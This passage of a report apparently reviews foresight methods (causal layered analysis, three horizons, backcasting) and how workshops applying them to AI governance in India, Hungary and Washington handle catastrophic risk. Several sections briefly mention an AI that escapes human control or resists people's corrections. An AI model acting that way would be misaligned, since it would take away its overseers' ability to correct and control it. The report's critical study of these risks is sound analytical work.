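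A game about working from home was more useful. Students and professors agreed that everyone would benefit, until the person playing a wife and mother said that she would lose her free time at home and her control over it. The method had drawn attention to a harm and to a group who would resist the policy. However, the player had imagined this woman's views, and nobody had asked real wives and mothers for theirs.

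### Three studies of AI

Farrow's *To Augment Human Capacity* (2019) covers 5,000 years of AI, starting long before computers because she connects AI with a human drive to extend our physical and mental powers. She combines causal layered analysis (CLA) with genealogy, Foucault's way of tracing how ideas change, and draws especially on his interest in sudden breaks. She concludes that warfare, displacement, ageing populations and worries about energy and the environment have changed the worldviews behind AI, and with them the headlines and research priorities. The abstract presents these troubles as influences on AI and mentions no catastrophe that AI might cause.

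Farrow later used the method with groups in *Extending the Participant's Voice to Guide Artificial Intelligence Transformation*. Workshop participants wrote user stories, a format from software design in which people explain what they need from a system. She analysed the stories with CLA and fictional user profiles, and drew up principles for teams that deploy AI. The principles are meant to help organisations adopt AI, which is a different problem from preventing a disaster.

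In *The itching back of a cyborg* (2020), Dufva and Slotte Dufva studied the phrases "AI as the new electricity" and "the fourth industrial revolution". Their material included a 2019 report on work, written for the European Commission, and a 2017 remark by Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the education company Coursera, that he could hardly think of an industry AI would not transform. They did the analysis themselves, without a workshop.

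Beneath the slogans, Dufva and Slotte Dufva found the argument that AI will spread through every industry, make each one more competitive and so benefit everybody. Its supporters present this progress as unstoppable, and the Commission's report warned that people who resist AI will only raise the cost of adapting to it. The worldview below that, which they call "capitalism on steroids", requires endless economic growth. The deepest layer is the myth of a cure for everything. They pair this myth with the Greek word *pharmakon*, which means both remedy and poison, because critics of technology make the opposite mistake and treat technology purely as a poison.

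Dufva and Slotte Dufva then built two alternatives. In the myth of the "eternal cyborg", people merge with machines to live longer, perhaps forever. They think this is still too centred on humans, and on rich white Western men in particular. In the other myth, AI is one member of an ecosystem, and people depend on it much as they depend on the bacteria in their gut. The new litany is "AI as one piece of the puzzle".

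The worldview that Dufva and Slotte Dufva find behind the slogans is open to doubt. Lenin said in 1920 that communism was Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country, so enthusiasm for a technology that transforms everything doesn't require a belief in capitalism. Ng and the Commission's writers may well hold the views attributed to them, but interviews would be better evidence than the slogans.

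In this paper, Dufva and Slotte Dufva treat catastrophe as one half of a false choice between AI as saviour and AI as doom. They want to move past that choice and write that AI will "most likely" be neither, but they offer no evidence for this claim about probability. Abandoning the idea of doom would not by itself make people safer.

Milojević and Inayatullah (2026), in *Love, Power, and Spirit*, began with their own experience. Inayatullah has written about robots and the law since the 1980s. Milojević, who had distrusted technology, found that ChatGPT removed the disadvantage she had faced when writing in a second language. They also collected metaphors for AI, from "surveillance monster" to "guardian angel", from workshops they had run.

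One application of causal layered analysis (CLA) to AI describes four scenarios. In the Wild West Web, companies exploit everyone in the name of freedom. In Don't Rock the Virtual Boat, governments regulate as little as they can. In the third, an adaptive future, communities own AI platforms together, and in the fourth, humans and AI evolve together spiritually. A CLA table then contrasts the present with a transformed future, layer by layer. At the level of myth, AI changes from a surveillance monster to a "partner in evolution".

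The harms in the article are mostly exclusion, surveillance and the use of AI in war, including targeting in Gaza. Milojević and Inayatullah object, for example, to online forms that make people born in Yugoslavia choose a country that still exists. They call for global rules on AI weapons, but none of their scenarios includes an AI that escapes human control or causes human extinction. In the transformed future, the AI is a good partner. The article assumes that people can build AI systems that behave this way, but whether they can is the main technical question in AI safety.

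Some of its causal claims are also weak. Milojević and Inayatullah say the link from digital omissions to people's deaths is measurable. Their cases are two deaths in immigration detention, which they attribute to delayed or denied medical care. They do not show that a form or an algorithm made the difference.

All these studies omit catastrophic risk or cover it only briefly, although the method does not require this. Inayatullah's 2009 manual suggested adding worldview risks and myth risks to risk simulations, and said that nobody had yet done so.

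### An illustration: "we are in a race"

People who argue about AI risk often say that their country or company is in a race and cannot risk slowing down. The table below analyzes that claim at each of the four layers, then reframes it with a different metaphor, climbers on one rope. The table is the author's own illustration and does not come from a workshop.

| Layer | "We are in a race" | "We are climbers on one rope" |
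|---|---|---|
| Litany | "Our rival is only six months behind" | "Two companies report the same dangerous fault" |
| Systemic causes | Chips, money and talent decide who leads, and rules slow us down | One company's failure can harm everyone, and nobody can check a rival's safety work |
| Worldview | Countries are rivals, and the leader will dictate terms | Rivals still share an interest in survival |
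| Myth or metaphor | A track with a finishing line and one winner | A rope that can save a climber or pull everyone down |
| Options | Spend more, restrict chip exports, loosen rules, guard secrets | Report accidents to each other, agree on limits and inspections, give rivals your safety methods |

Giving a rival your safety methods is foolish in the first column and sensible in the second. A third group, such as countries with no leading AI company, might feel like passengers in a car that someone else is racing. They would probably want a say in the speed limit, which neither list includes.

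Most of these options are already familiar to AI governance specialists, but CLA could help a group that has only ever discussed how to win the AI race. It also shows that the race metaphor contains factual assumptions that may be false, such as that there is a finishing line and that the winner will be safe from the loser's accidents.

A simple game shows how much depends on those assumptions. Suppose two countries each choose to develop AI quickly or carefully. If both are careful, each gets 2 points. If both are quick, each gets 1. If only one is quick, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each country gets 1 more point by being quick, so both are quick and each gets 1 point instead of 2.

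Now suppose that developing AI quickly also endangers both countries, and that each country's own expected loss from the danger it adds is *d* points. Being quick is now worth 1 − *d*. If *d* is more than 1, each country should be careful even if its rival isn't, and the rope is the better metaphor. If *d* is less than 1, both are still tempted to race. An enforceable agreement would leave both countries better off even when *d* is zero, so someone who thinks carefully about the race could arrive at the idea of inspections without changing the metaphor.

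CLA gives an analyst no way to estimate *d*, which depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely about the likelihood. A group may start to believe that *d* is large simply because it likes the rope metaphor.

### Evidence from workshops

In the 2009 manual, Inayatullah concedes that case studies showing CLA to be more effective in policymaking "have yet to be completed" and calls for research on whether it improves scenarios. The manual instead quotes praise from users, including by a Brisbane City Council official who called CLA "empowering" for staff, and by students who said it had freed their imagination. The 2019 guide has many more case studies but again compares none of them with another method.

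The manual's most detailed case is a workshop on the ageing workforce that Debbie Terranova ran for Brisbane City Council. Managers invented headlines from the future, including one about sewage in the streets because everyone who could fix it had retired. Each table then played a different generation. Terranova reported that the discussion became broader and more positive, and that participants considered more policies. She judged the success of her own workshop, and there was no comparison group. A good facilitator might have got the same result just by asking people to imagine being younger.

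Inayatullah used CLA with senior managers at Southern Cross University in Australia after a cut in government funding, and he calls this the "most difficult and least satisfying" of all his analyses. The managers could hardly get outside their usual way of thinking about money, because their own jobs depended on it. Andy Hines and other professional futurists have also said that CLA is far harder to use where an organisation's culture is uniform. This is a serious weakness for work on AI risk. An AI company whose staff all believe they are in a race would gain most from examining that belief, but CLA would probably be hardest to use there.

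Chris Riedy's *An Integral extension of causal layered analysis* compares CLA with Integral Theory, Ken Wilber's scheme for combining four perspectives: individual behaviour, social systems, personal psychology and shared culture. Riedy argues that CLA favours culture, since its two "deeper" layers are both cultural. A superficial account of a myth is no deeper than a careful study of emissions. He adds that CLA neglects individual psychology, which matters when one powerful person can decide the outcome. That could easily be true of AI, where the heads of a few companies make many of the important decisions.

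Riedy also thinks that some participants cannot step outside their own worldview, even with help, and that CLA provides no clear basis for judging which worldview or scenario is preferable. He proposes ranking them by how developed and inclusive they are, but this settles the question only for people who already accept Wilber's theory of human development. Riedy admits that his proposals may be unworkable. He still considers CLA valuable for drawing attention to culture.

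### When a layer is wrong

Someone who gets a systemic cause wrong can often find out. In Inayatullah's 2019 guide, a headline reports rising cancer rates among Australian women. The cause could be smoking, stress or better screening, and each would produce different evidence. If it's screening, for example, doctors should be finding more early cancers without a matching rise in deaths. The guide also lists possible underlying metaphors, including "It's a man's world" and "Women can do it all", but gives no observation that would favour one over the other.

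An analysis can be mistaken at the deeper layers. The Bangkok participants blamed colonialism for their country's preference for cities, but no European power ever colonised Thailand. Western ideas may have arrived in other ways, or the preference may have been Thai all along. Virmajoki (2022), in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, gives an example from futures research itself. Writers who predict a new "post-normal" science contrast it with the "normal science" of the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, in which, they say, values go unspoken. Virmajoki checked this claim against Kuhn's book and found that Kuhn explicitly discussed how scientists disagree over applying their values.

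It is also unclear which layer provides evidence for which. A University of Turku blog post, *Duck, You Sucker! Causal Layered Analysis and Philosophy of Science*, asks whether explanations at the systemic layer support the account of the worldview, or whether people need the worldview before they can explain anything. If a group uses each layer as evidence for the other, it can build a story that is consistent but wrong throughout.

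Inayatullah replies that CLA is for opening up alternative futures and does not predict, so its answers are "neither right nor wrong". This works as a defence of brainstorming, because the value of an option does not depend on how someone thought of it. A false theory about Thai history could still lead to a good transport policy. Likewise, an analyst could accept the idea of sharing accident reports between AI companies and ignore the story about climbers.

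But Inayatullah also makes predictions about what works, and these could be false. He writes in the 2005 article that policies on birth rates will be useless if they do not reach the layers of worldview and myth, and in the 2019 guide that a preferred future is unlikely to come about without a story to support it. He accepts that such claims need evidence in academic research, and recommends interviews and surveys to find out which metaphors people hold, but in workshops he is content with a moment of insight. An AI risk analyst who wants to know why the public ignores a warning needs the surveys, because a workshop may attribute to the public a metaphor that only the participants hold.

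Even the claim that CLA opens up options is testable. Researchers could give similar groups the same AI problem and the same amount of time, with half using CLA and half holding an ordinary discussion. Judges who don't know which groups used CLA could then count the options on each group's list that are both new and workable. The researchers could also check whether either set of groups noticed dangers that the other missed.

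## The three horizons framework and AI regulation in India

People who finish a causal layered analysis may have a new metaphor but still not know how to get from the present system to the one they want. Futurists often use the three horizons framework for that step. Workshop participants draw three curves on one chart to represent the way things work now, the system that may replace it, and the contested transition between them. Two organisations, the Odyssean Institute and Sustainable Living Lab, have run a version of this exercise on AI regulation in India.

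### Three patterns at once

The framework began in management consulting. In the 1999 book *The Alchemy of Growth*, three McKinsey consultants told managers to defend their core business in the short term, build new businesses in the medium term and create options for the long term. According to Future Stewards, the group that now looks after the framework, the futurists' version took shape in a British government project on transport that published its reports in 2006. For that project, Bill Sharpe and Anthony Hodgson used the three horizons to look fifty years ahead in *Intelligent Infrastructure Futures*.

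Andrew Curry and Hodgson described the method in the Journal of Futures Studies in 2008 and updated their article in 2020 as *Seeing in Multiple Horizons*. In their version, all three horizons exist today and only their relative weight changes, instead of one horizon following another. Horizon 1 is the present system, which fits the world less and less well as conditions change. Horizon 3 is a different system, marginal today, that may take over because it suits the new conditions better. Horizon 2 is the transition, in which people experiment and argue about where to go.

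Curry and Hodgson's main example is energy. The present system is centralised and runs on fossil fuels, and customers expect power on demand. At its edges, some people promote renewable energy, others local production, and others lower consumption, so the emerging system starts out as several rival visions. In the transition, governments subsidise renewables, energy companies invest in capturing carbon dioxide, and people disagree about whether the problem is global warming, security of supply or fairness. Established companies can take "green" to mean "clean" and ignore the part about decentralisation. Similarly, one person may take "safe AI" to mean AI that people can always shut down, while another takes it to mean a product that doesn't offend customers.

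On the chart, time runs along the bottom and prevalence up the side. The present system's curve starts high and falls, the transition's curve rises to a peak in the middle and then falls, and the emerging system's curve starts near zero and rises last. Curry and Hodgson acknowledge that these shapes assume every system grows, peaks and declines along a bell curve. The curves enclose a triangle in the middle of the chart, where the present system has begun to fall and its successor is still weak. They think people face the important choices here.

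Nobody measures the height of the curves in a three horizons diagram. *Three Horizons*, a guide from H3Uni, an organisation that teaches the method, lists "viability" and "strategic fit" as other labels for the vertical axis, but a system can stay dominant long after it has stopped being viable. Facilitators also assume from the start that the present system is failing, which is a poor starting point for a group that needs to find out whether existing laws can cope with AI.

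### The order of the questions

*Three horizons* (Sharpe, Hodgson and colleagues, 2016) divides a workshop into five steps and illustrates them with a Scottish local authority that was preparing for a new school curriculum. Participants began with signs that the present system was failing, such as digital teaching tools that called the role of the classroom into question. They then described the future they hoped for, in which children would take more responsibility for their learning. Next they looked for "pockets of the future in the present", places in Scotland or abroad where people already worked in the new way. They considered the transition only after these three steps, listing innovations already under way, such as online courses open to anyone. Finally, they decided which features of the old system to keep.

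Facilitators discuss the transition late in the process because, as H3Uni explains, nobody can tell where an innovation is leading without some idea of the future system. Practitioners call innovations that prolong the present system sustaining, or H2-minus, and those that help to replace it transformative, or H2-plus. Curry and Hodgson count power companies' attempts to charge renewable producers for using the grid as sustaining, and pension funds' sales of fossil fuel shares as transformative. Solar panels could turn out to be either. Sharpe and colleagues point out that households with panels could become producers and weaken the big energy companies, but those companies could also absorb the technology.

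The distinction is useful for AI policy, but it depends on a goal that participants have to supply. For example, someone who wants governments to license powerful AI would consider voluntary safety testing of AI models transformative if it trains the inspectors that a licensing agency will need. Someone who wants communities to own AI would say the same tests sustain the present system, because they make a few large companies look trustworthy. The framework helps these two people state their disagreement clearly, but it doesn't give them a way to settle it.

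Participants in the British transport project concluded that increased travel was cancelling out the gains from greater efficiency, so a sustainable system would also need cities and working habits that reduced travel. AI safety could have a similar problem. If engineers halve each system's chance of causing an accident while companies deploy three times as many systems, the expected number of accidents rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). An analyst who looks only at improvements to individual systems would miss this.

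### The Horizon Summit

In a July 2026 essay for the *Journal of Futures Studies*, James Balzer presents the Horizon Summit, a series of six workshops, two for each horizon. The Odyssean Institute first tried it on the aftermath of a nuclear strike, then worked with Sustainable Living Lab to apply it to India.

| Stage | Workshop | What participants do |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon 1: inherited risks | Stakeholder mapping | Sort people and organisations by power and interest, and pick out the "subjects", who have high interest and low power |
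| Horizon 1: inherited risks | Domain mapping | Work out how serious the threats to the subjects are, how exposed the subjects are and what makes matters worse |
| Horizon 2: policy scenarios | Causal layered analysis | Describe the surface features, worldview and metaphors of each scenario |
| Horizon 2: policy scenarios | XLRM matrix, from robust decision making | List outside factors, policy levers, the relationships between them and measures of success |
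| Horizon 3: preferred future | Stress testing | Judge how well each scenario could absorb a shock, adapt to it and transform |
| Horizon 3: preferred future | Backcasting | Work backwards from the preferred future to the actions that would lead to it |

Participants build the scenarios around two variables: the ability of public bodies to analyse, carry out and evaluate policy, and the ability of society at large to authorise and support it. A country with expert ministries and a distrustful public, for example, would be strong on the first and weak on the second.

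In the Indian exercise, participants found that the technology sector was moving much faster than the institutions meant to regulate it, and that big technology companies and investors dominated near-term governance. Their preferred scenario was "Harmony and Prosperity for All", in which the state, industry and society work as balanced partners to sustain innovation while protecting fairness and accountability. The two alternatives, "Technocratic Illusion" and "Big Society", illustrated the dangers of regulatory capture, overregulation and a fragmented society. Participants concluded that resilient governance in India would have to absorb shocks such as data misuse and job losses, adapt through more flexible rules, and transform by giving the public a part in overseeing AI.

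These conclusions are sensible, but they would suit almost any country. Few people would object to harmony and prosperity, and the hard question is what to give up when innovation and fairness conflict. The nuclear exercise produced far more specific results, including seaweed as emergency food, local distribution hubs, and crops that tolerate the extra ultraviolet light expected after a nuclear war. Its participants also chose indicators that a government could track, such as the size of regional emergency equipment stockpiles. Balzer gives no such indicators for India, and the harms in the Indian case don't include an AI system that escapes human control.

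Balzer acknowledges that the Summit does not reproduce Curry and Hodgson's three simultaneous patterns. Participants instead move from historical risks, through medium-term scenarios, to the long-term future they prefer, which brings back something like the consultants' 1999 sequence. This is a reasonable choice because a sequence is easy to run and ends with a list of actions, while many foresight exercises stop at the diagnosis.

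But the Summit also leaves out the most distinctive part of Curry and Hodgson's version. None of its six workshops is devoted to finding existing examples of the desired future, or to sorting current innovations into those that sustain the present system and those that help replace it. The Indian participants had just identified big technology companies as the dominant force. The obvious next question, which is central to Curry and Hodgson's version, was whether each proposed rule would loosen or tighten the companies' hold, since large firms can often bear compliance costs more easily than small ones.

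The organisers presented the findings to policymakers and people from industry at an Intel-hosted preparatory event for the India AI Impact Summit 2026, an international meeting. Some of the discussion continued in a long-term study group, which intends to make the framework part of regulatory analysis in India. Most workshops achieve less, although the group has not yet changed any rules. Balzer describes the group as bringing together the outlooks of government and industry. That description omits society, the third partner in the preferred scenario, and the "subjects" whose lack of power the first workshop was designed to reveal.

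All of this comes from an advocate of the framework. Balzer reports that the nuclear exercise moved participants from reacting to crises towards preparing for them, and that its findings are influencing work at the UK Cabinet Office and Ministry of Defence. The essay includes no survey of participants, comparison with another method, statement from an official, or number of participants for either exercise.

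### Evidence from other fields

Sharpe and colleagues have used the original framework in about 180 situations and trained 135 people to use it, but they say their paper neither tests its effectiveness nor meets the usual standards of social science. They offer their claims as propositions for others to examine. H3Uni lists more than twenty journal articles on or using the framework, with subjects from wildfires in Catalonia to children's rights in the United States. This shows that people find the method easy to adopt, but not that it helps them make better plans.

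Professional evaluators have also used the framework. Goldman, Kendrick and colleagues (2025) sent a three horizons survey about the future of their own field to more than 100 people, and 39 replied. Their study did not test the method.

Independent evaluations of the method are hard to find. Reed, Kopansky and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming tropical peatland governance to manage climate risks*, set out to evaluate the method as well as apply it, but their team included Ioan Fazey, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, and Ian Kendrick, a founder of H3Uni. They ran workshops in Peru, the Democratic Republic of Congo and the Republic of Congo on how to protect carbon-rich peatlands, and wanted to assess whether the method could produce options that dealt with "existential" risks. They used the term for questions about why the institutions that govern peatlands exist and whom they should serve,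 not for human extinction.

The most informative part of the study came about because the researchers could not get a research permit in Indonesia in time, so they held structured discussions there with companies and policymakers instead of three horizons workshops. Two themes stood out in all four countries: giving local communities more power, and paying people to look after land that benefits everyone. Since these themes emerged in Indonesia without the workshops, the workshops may not have been needed to find them. This is weak evidence, because the researchers designed the Indonesian discussions to cover similar topics and analysed them in the same framework. The themes may also have come from the researchers, whose literature review fed into the workshops.

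Armanto (2024), in *Futures participation as anticipatory practice*, reports a better-designed test of a similar kind of workshop. In November 2017, 47 farmers and others in Finnish agriculture attended one of two one-day events. They pictured the future twenty years ahead, imagined the farming they hoped for in a changing climate and listed actions that would help bring it about. Of these participants, 26 completed a questionnaire before and after the event on "futures consciousness", which includes long-term thinking, openness to alternatives and belief in one's own influence. Armanto found no statistically significant change in futures consciousness, which is very similar to what Sharpe and colleagues claim their method develops.

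The study may have been too small to detect a real effect. With 26 people, a before-and-after test has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the change is at least about 0.55 standard deviations (2.8 ÷ √26). The questionnaire also measures fairly stable personality traits, which one day is unlikely to change. In a follow-up survey of 13 farmers and interviews with six of them, Armanto found that participants had absorbed the experience into their daily lives, but without a comparison group it is impossible to tell how much the workshop contributed. Still, the study shows that organisers should not assume their workshops empower people.

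A proper trial would be cheap. Future Stewards reports that the University of York teaches 150 to 175 undergraduates at a time to use three horizons in planning changes to the city. Lecturers could compare the method with an ordinary planning exercise, using the same kind of blind test that would suit causal layered analysis. City officials would judge the plans without knowing which method produced them. With 160 students in groups of five, each method would produce 16 plans. One class could detect only a large difference, of about one standard deviation, but several classes together could detect a smaller one.

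### Gradual transitions and fast technology

Curry and Hodgson expect a transition in energy to take 30 to 50 years. They also cite the futurist Graham Molitor's view that new ideas can take 30 to 100 years to move from the margins to the mainstream. AI is advancing much faster. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of software tasks that AI can complete grows roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, a law that took three years to write and pass would come into force when AI could handle tasks about 1,000 times as long as when drafting began. A planned, gradual transition looks badly suited to a technology that changes this quickly.

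The best reply is that the curves should describe institutions, with AI as the changing environment around them. India's present system of regulation consists of ministries, laws and companies, which change slowly however fast the technology does. Faster progress in AI makes that system's curve fall more steeply, which gives regulators a reason to start building its replacement sooner. The method doesn't require a long timescale either. H3Uni allows for abrupt changes and for horizons that span ten years or fifty. Curry and Hodgson expect shorter transitions in computing than in energy. Sharpe and colleagues say that a group can draw a map in a few hours, so a regulator could redraw it every few months. Regulators who can't know what AI will do in three years can still favour measures that would be useful in many cases, such as training inspectors, collecting accident reports and gaining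 the power to update technical rules without a new law.

This is a good reply for ordinary regulation but a much weaker one for catastrophic risk. People get through the transition by trial and error, and Curry and Hodgson expect some experiments to fail after costing a great deal of money. That is acceptable only if society can recover from the failures. H3Uni's guide does include versions of the chart with worse outcomes, in which the old system absorbs every innovation, a boom in new technology ends in a crash, or the old system suddenly collapses. The alternative survives in all of them, and after the collapse it eventually takes over. The curves also carry no probabilities, so users need forecasters to estimate how much time they have.

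A facilitator could add a version in which nothing recovers, and ask participants at the fourth step which current innovations make that outcome more likely. Participants would then look for harms as well as plan a transition. The nuclear exercise is a useful precedent, because its participants assumed the strike had already happened and worked out what would fail next. A group could do the same with a serious AI accident.

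## Backcasting from good AI futures in Hungary and Washington

The last workshop in the Horizon Summit is a backcasting exercise, in which participants describe a future they want and work backwards to the actions that would bring it about. Researchers have also used backcasting on its own to think about AI, including in Hungary in 2022 and in Washington in 2024. The method could help with choosing actions and deciding which outcomes to aim for, two of the four tasks of AI risk analysis. It does not estimate how likely the desired future is.

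### Robinson's method

Backcasting grew out of a dispute about energy in the 1970s. Forecasters extended past trends, predicted a rapid rise in consumption, and looked mainly to large fossil fuel and nuclear plants to supply it. *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007) describes how critics instead began with a society that needed little energy and used renewable sources, then asked which policies would lead there. The Canadian researcher John Robinson turned this idea into a step-by-step procedure in 1982, and his *Futures under glass* (1990) proposed it for changes over the next 20 to 100 years.

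The main reason to start from a desired future is that a trend may be the problem. A government that expects energy demand to double will build enough power stations to meet it, and will then need customers for the extra power. Dreborg, a Swedish researcher whose work Quist reviews, adds that people's sense of what is reasonable can prevent change. He recommends backcasting for complex problems that require major change, that markets handle badly, and that leave enough time to develop alternatives. AI risk fits this description, except that there may not be enough time.

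Robinson's procedure has six steps. The analyst first decides what the study is for, then sets goals and limits, such as a ceiling on emissions. Next, the analyst describes the present system and the materials that flow through it, and lists the outside factors the study will take as given. The last two steps are to build a scenario that meets the goals and to work out its social, economic and environmental effects. If the scenario is physically impossible or does too much harm, the analyst rebuilds it and checks again.

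Robinson wanted governments to compare several futures, including how feasible each was and what it would involve, rather than treat the result as a blueprint. He also pointed out that people can work back from a future they dread to find out how to avoid it, which is probably the version AI risk analysts need most.

Few backcasters explain how to work backwards from the goal. Quist compared four versions of the method and found that two had no separate step for this, while the other two had the step but named no techniques. In principle, a group asks what must already have happened just before the goal, then asks the same question about each answer until it reaches something people can do now. Two other Swedish researchers, Höjer and Mattsson, add a forecast. They use backcasting only if present trends are unlikely to reach the goal, and they check the steps with ordinary models.

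In the early versions, experts did this work and gave the results to policymakers. Participatory backcasting, which Dutch researchers developed in the early 1990s, brings in companies, government, research bodies and public interest groups to write the vision. These groups know things the experts don't and control the money and organisations the plan will need. Quist divides the participatory version into five stages: studying the problem, developing a vision, working backwards, agreeing on next steps, and getting organisations to carry them out. Robinson later took a participatory approach too, having residents of a river basin in western Canada adjust a computer model until its results matched the future they wanted.

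Experts are better placed than participants to notice that a future is physically impossible, but participants can better say whether they want it. Either group can mistake a slightly improved present for a desirable future. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) therefore advises mapping the range of possible futures in a separate exercise before backcasting. Neither of the two AI workshops included such an exercise.

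### Sixteen experts in Hungary

In the summer of 2022, researchers from two Hungarian universities held two one-day workshops on what AI should be like in 2060. Their paper, *Entangled AI* (Köves, Feher et al., 2024), reports that they searched the leading journals and found no earlier backcasting project on the desired future of AI in general. The 16 participants included developers from energy and car companies, a lawyer, professors, two doctoral students, the head of a non-profit promoting open-source knowledge, and a journalist. All were white and only one was a woman, which the researchers regret and attribute to the make-up of Hungary's AI workforce.

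On the first day, participants moved between tables in changing groups and wrote headlines from an ideal future. The researchers combined the headlines into one text, which the participants revised. On the second day, small groups set goals for 2060 in four areas and chose steps for 2050, 2040 and 2025. The group spent about six hours on the vision and four on the route to it. The researchers then spent ten hours drawing a systems map, a diagram with arrows showing which factors influence which.

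In the vision, AI serves people, society and nature together. People live in self-organised communities and use liquid democracy, in which voters can either vote on an issue directly or pass their vote to someone else. The technology is open source, its ownership is decentralised, and the profit motive matters less than it does today. The researchers named this "entangled AI", after the quantum effect in which distant particles remain linked, but the participants never used the phrase.

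Individual wellbeing is at the centre of the map, with ten factors feeding into it. Social justice, social wellbeing, social resilience and ecological sustainability each have at least four incoming arrows. Some other factors have only outgoing arrows, and the researchers call these preconditions. They include respect for the planet's limits, openness about how AI works, and continued human oversight of AI development.

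The participants therefore assumed human oversight, and nothing else on the map can weaken it. They also assumed that AI would be fully capable of developing itself. An AI risk analyst would want an arrow from AI's abilities to human oversight, because a system that can redesign itself may become too complex for people to check, or may resist their corrections. The participants had settled whether people can keep control of such a system before they started.

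They were confident because they thought of AI as a mirror of human values, so that greedy people would get a greedy AI and wiser people a wiser one. But *Artifical intelligence serving the future* (Köves, Vicsek and colleagues, 2023) starts from Max Tegmark's definition of AI as a machine's ability to achieve complex goals, which allows for a machine that is very good at achieving goals nobody meant to give it. When Corvinus University of Budapest publicised the study in *There is a chance to a perfect future* (2024), Köves said that the ideal future was possible if people did not give up control of AI. This makes loss of control sound like a choice, but AI safety researchers also worry that people could lose control without choosing to.

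It's reasonable to make human control part of a desired future, but participants should then work out how people would keep it, which is the kind of question backcasting is designed for. People would need a way to notice when an AI had changed itself for the worse, the power to stop it, and a reason to use that power even when the system was making them rich. The article suggests that communities of experts could oversee AI, but it doesn't explain how. It also doesn't list the steps toward the desired future that participants chose for 2050, 2040 and 2025.

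Köves and colleagues count it as an advantage that backcasting kept participants away from pessimistic and extreme outcomes, but this is a defect for an analyst looking for ways AI could cause serious harm. The preference for openness shows why. Open code lets outsiders inspect an AI system and adapt it to their own community, but it also lets them remove its safeguards. Participants imagining an ideal future had no reason to include terrorists among the users, so they did not have to weigh these two effects against each other.

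The vision is also less neutral than its language of harmony suggests. AI would curb above-average consumption, and most participants agreed that the profit motive must lose its dominance. Many people would oppose both ideas. The case for such a goal depends partly on who chose it, and the 16 participants, who mostly worked in technology or universities, can't represent the people whose consumption AI would curb.

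Backcasting can start from more than one vision of the future. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Kyosovska, Mizsei and colleagues, 2025) describes two futures, developed with 21 experts, for how AI could change European research and jobs by 2045. One has global coordination, market-led growth and extensive automation. The other is slower and more human-centred, but governments lead it in a fragmented world. The pair is more useful for risk analysis than a single harmonious vision because each future has visible drawbacks. People who want AI to develop slowly, for example, may also want the international coordination that the slower future lacks.

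### Two futures in Washington

On 12 June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to present-day decisions, brought 12 people together in Washington for seven hours. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the day as a trial of a new method that combines backcasting with history. The participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, officials and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection with RAND or the institute.

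The organisers thought that a society with advanced AI might be too strange for people to imagine without help, and that history would remind them how different the past was from the present. Participants had no time to write their own visions, so each of two groups received a scenario of human flourishing in 2045. RAND adapted one, *Rising Choir*, from the group Existential Hope, and RAND staff wrote the other, *The Singularis*.

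In *Rising Choir*, an open-source AI tool gathers the opinions of billions of people and helps them decide everything from the location of drinking fountains to international treaties. Humanoid robots outnumber people two to one and do more than 95% of daily tasks. In *The Singularis*, people with and without AI implants live together peacefully, everyone works about ten hours a week, and AI systems allocate resources.

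The organisers asked participants to imagine that they had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how AI had, to everyone's surprise, made this world possible. The book was to explain what people had done between 2025 and 2030, what happened next, and what surprises helped or got in the way. After an hour, a professional journalist interviewed each group's spokesperson as if the book had just come out. Over lunch, historians presented case studies on machines that replaced workers, on electricity and stock market bubbles, and on the monopolies of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The groups then revised their stories.

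The group working on *The Singularis* produced the clearest path. Patients with chronic diseases would demand AI implants as treatment, regulators would approve them, and the implants would gradually go beyond curing illness to give people new abilities. Tracing this path did what advocates of backcasting promise, because it led participants to a decision that regulators might have to make soon about where treatment ends and enhancement begins. Participants also asked who would get the implants and whether some would make people better criminals.

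The other group spent most of the morning doubting its scenario, with good reason. In *Rising Choir*, the world economy grows twentyfold by 2045. Growth from 2024 would have to average about 15% a year (20^(1/21) ≈ 1.153). Even the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament thought it unlikely that growth would exceed 15% in any single year before 2100. The scenario also has no AGI, although AGI is the usual explanation for growth on that scale. A forecaster could have pointed this out before the workshop, and participants might then have spent the morning on a more plausible scenario.

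Lempert and colleagues chose not to discuss doomsday scenarios or existential risk from AGI. They argue that asking what is most likely to happen can make people passive, while asking what they want makes them think about what to do. This is a sensible approach for a one-day exercise. But one of the scenarios, *The Singularis*, lists existential risk from AI among the problems that remain in 2045, so its group was planning a route to a world that might still end in catastrophe.

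Leaving the risk out may also have affected the participants' views on policy. Some of them discussed the open letters in which scientists had warned of extinction, and noted that large AI companies had responded by proposing a licensing system, which could be read as an attempt to keep out competitors. That suspicion is a strong argument against licensing if AI poses no catastrophic danger, but if it does, licensing could be worth having even though it protects large companies. The participants had no reason to weigh the danger against the harm to competition.

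The organisers believe that the history helped. In the morning the groups mostly criticised their scenarios, and in the afternoon they talked more broadly about how institutions might change. But participants may simply have been ready to move on by the afternoon, having already made their objections. They had also received about 30 pages of the case studies before the workshop, so the morning session wasn't free of history either.

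The choice of cases probably influenced the conclusions too. After hearing about monopolies and investment bubbles, participants focused on concentrated economic power, the decline in public research spending and the shortage of technical experts in government. Those are real problems, and participants suggested some useful responses, including more flexible regulation and international cooperation. A case study of nuclear weapons might have led them to different problems and responses.

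Lempert and colleagues recommend that future participants write their own scenarios, even if this takes a second day, and that organisers supply more data and invite a wider range of people. They acknowledge that they did not formally evaluate the effect of the history, and suggest doing so by surveying participants before and after, analysing the discussions, and running several workshops in which only some groups receive the case studies. The last method would properly test the effect, and other futurists could use it.

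### Theories of victory

AI safety researchers write "theories of victory", a practice that resembles backcasting. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, defines these in a review of scenario methods as descriptions of how people avoid an existential catastrophe. One theory might be that governments agree on strong international regulation, and another that making AI safe turns out to be technically easy. Hobbhahn and colleagues have described six such paths, and Räuker and Aird have proposed five categories that largely overlap with them.

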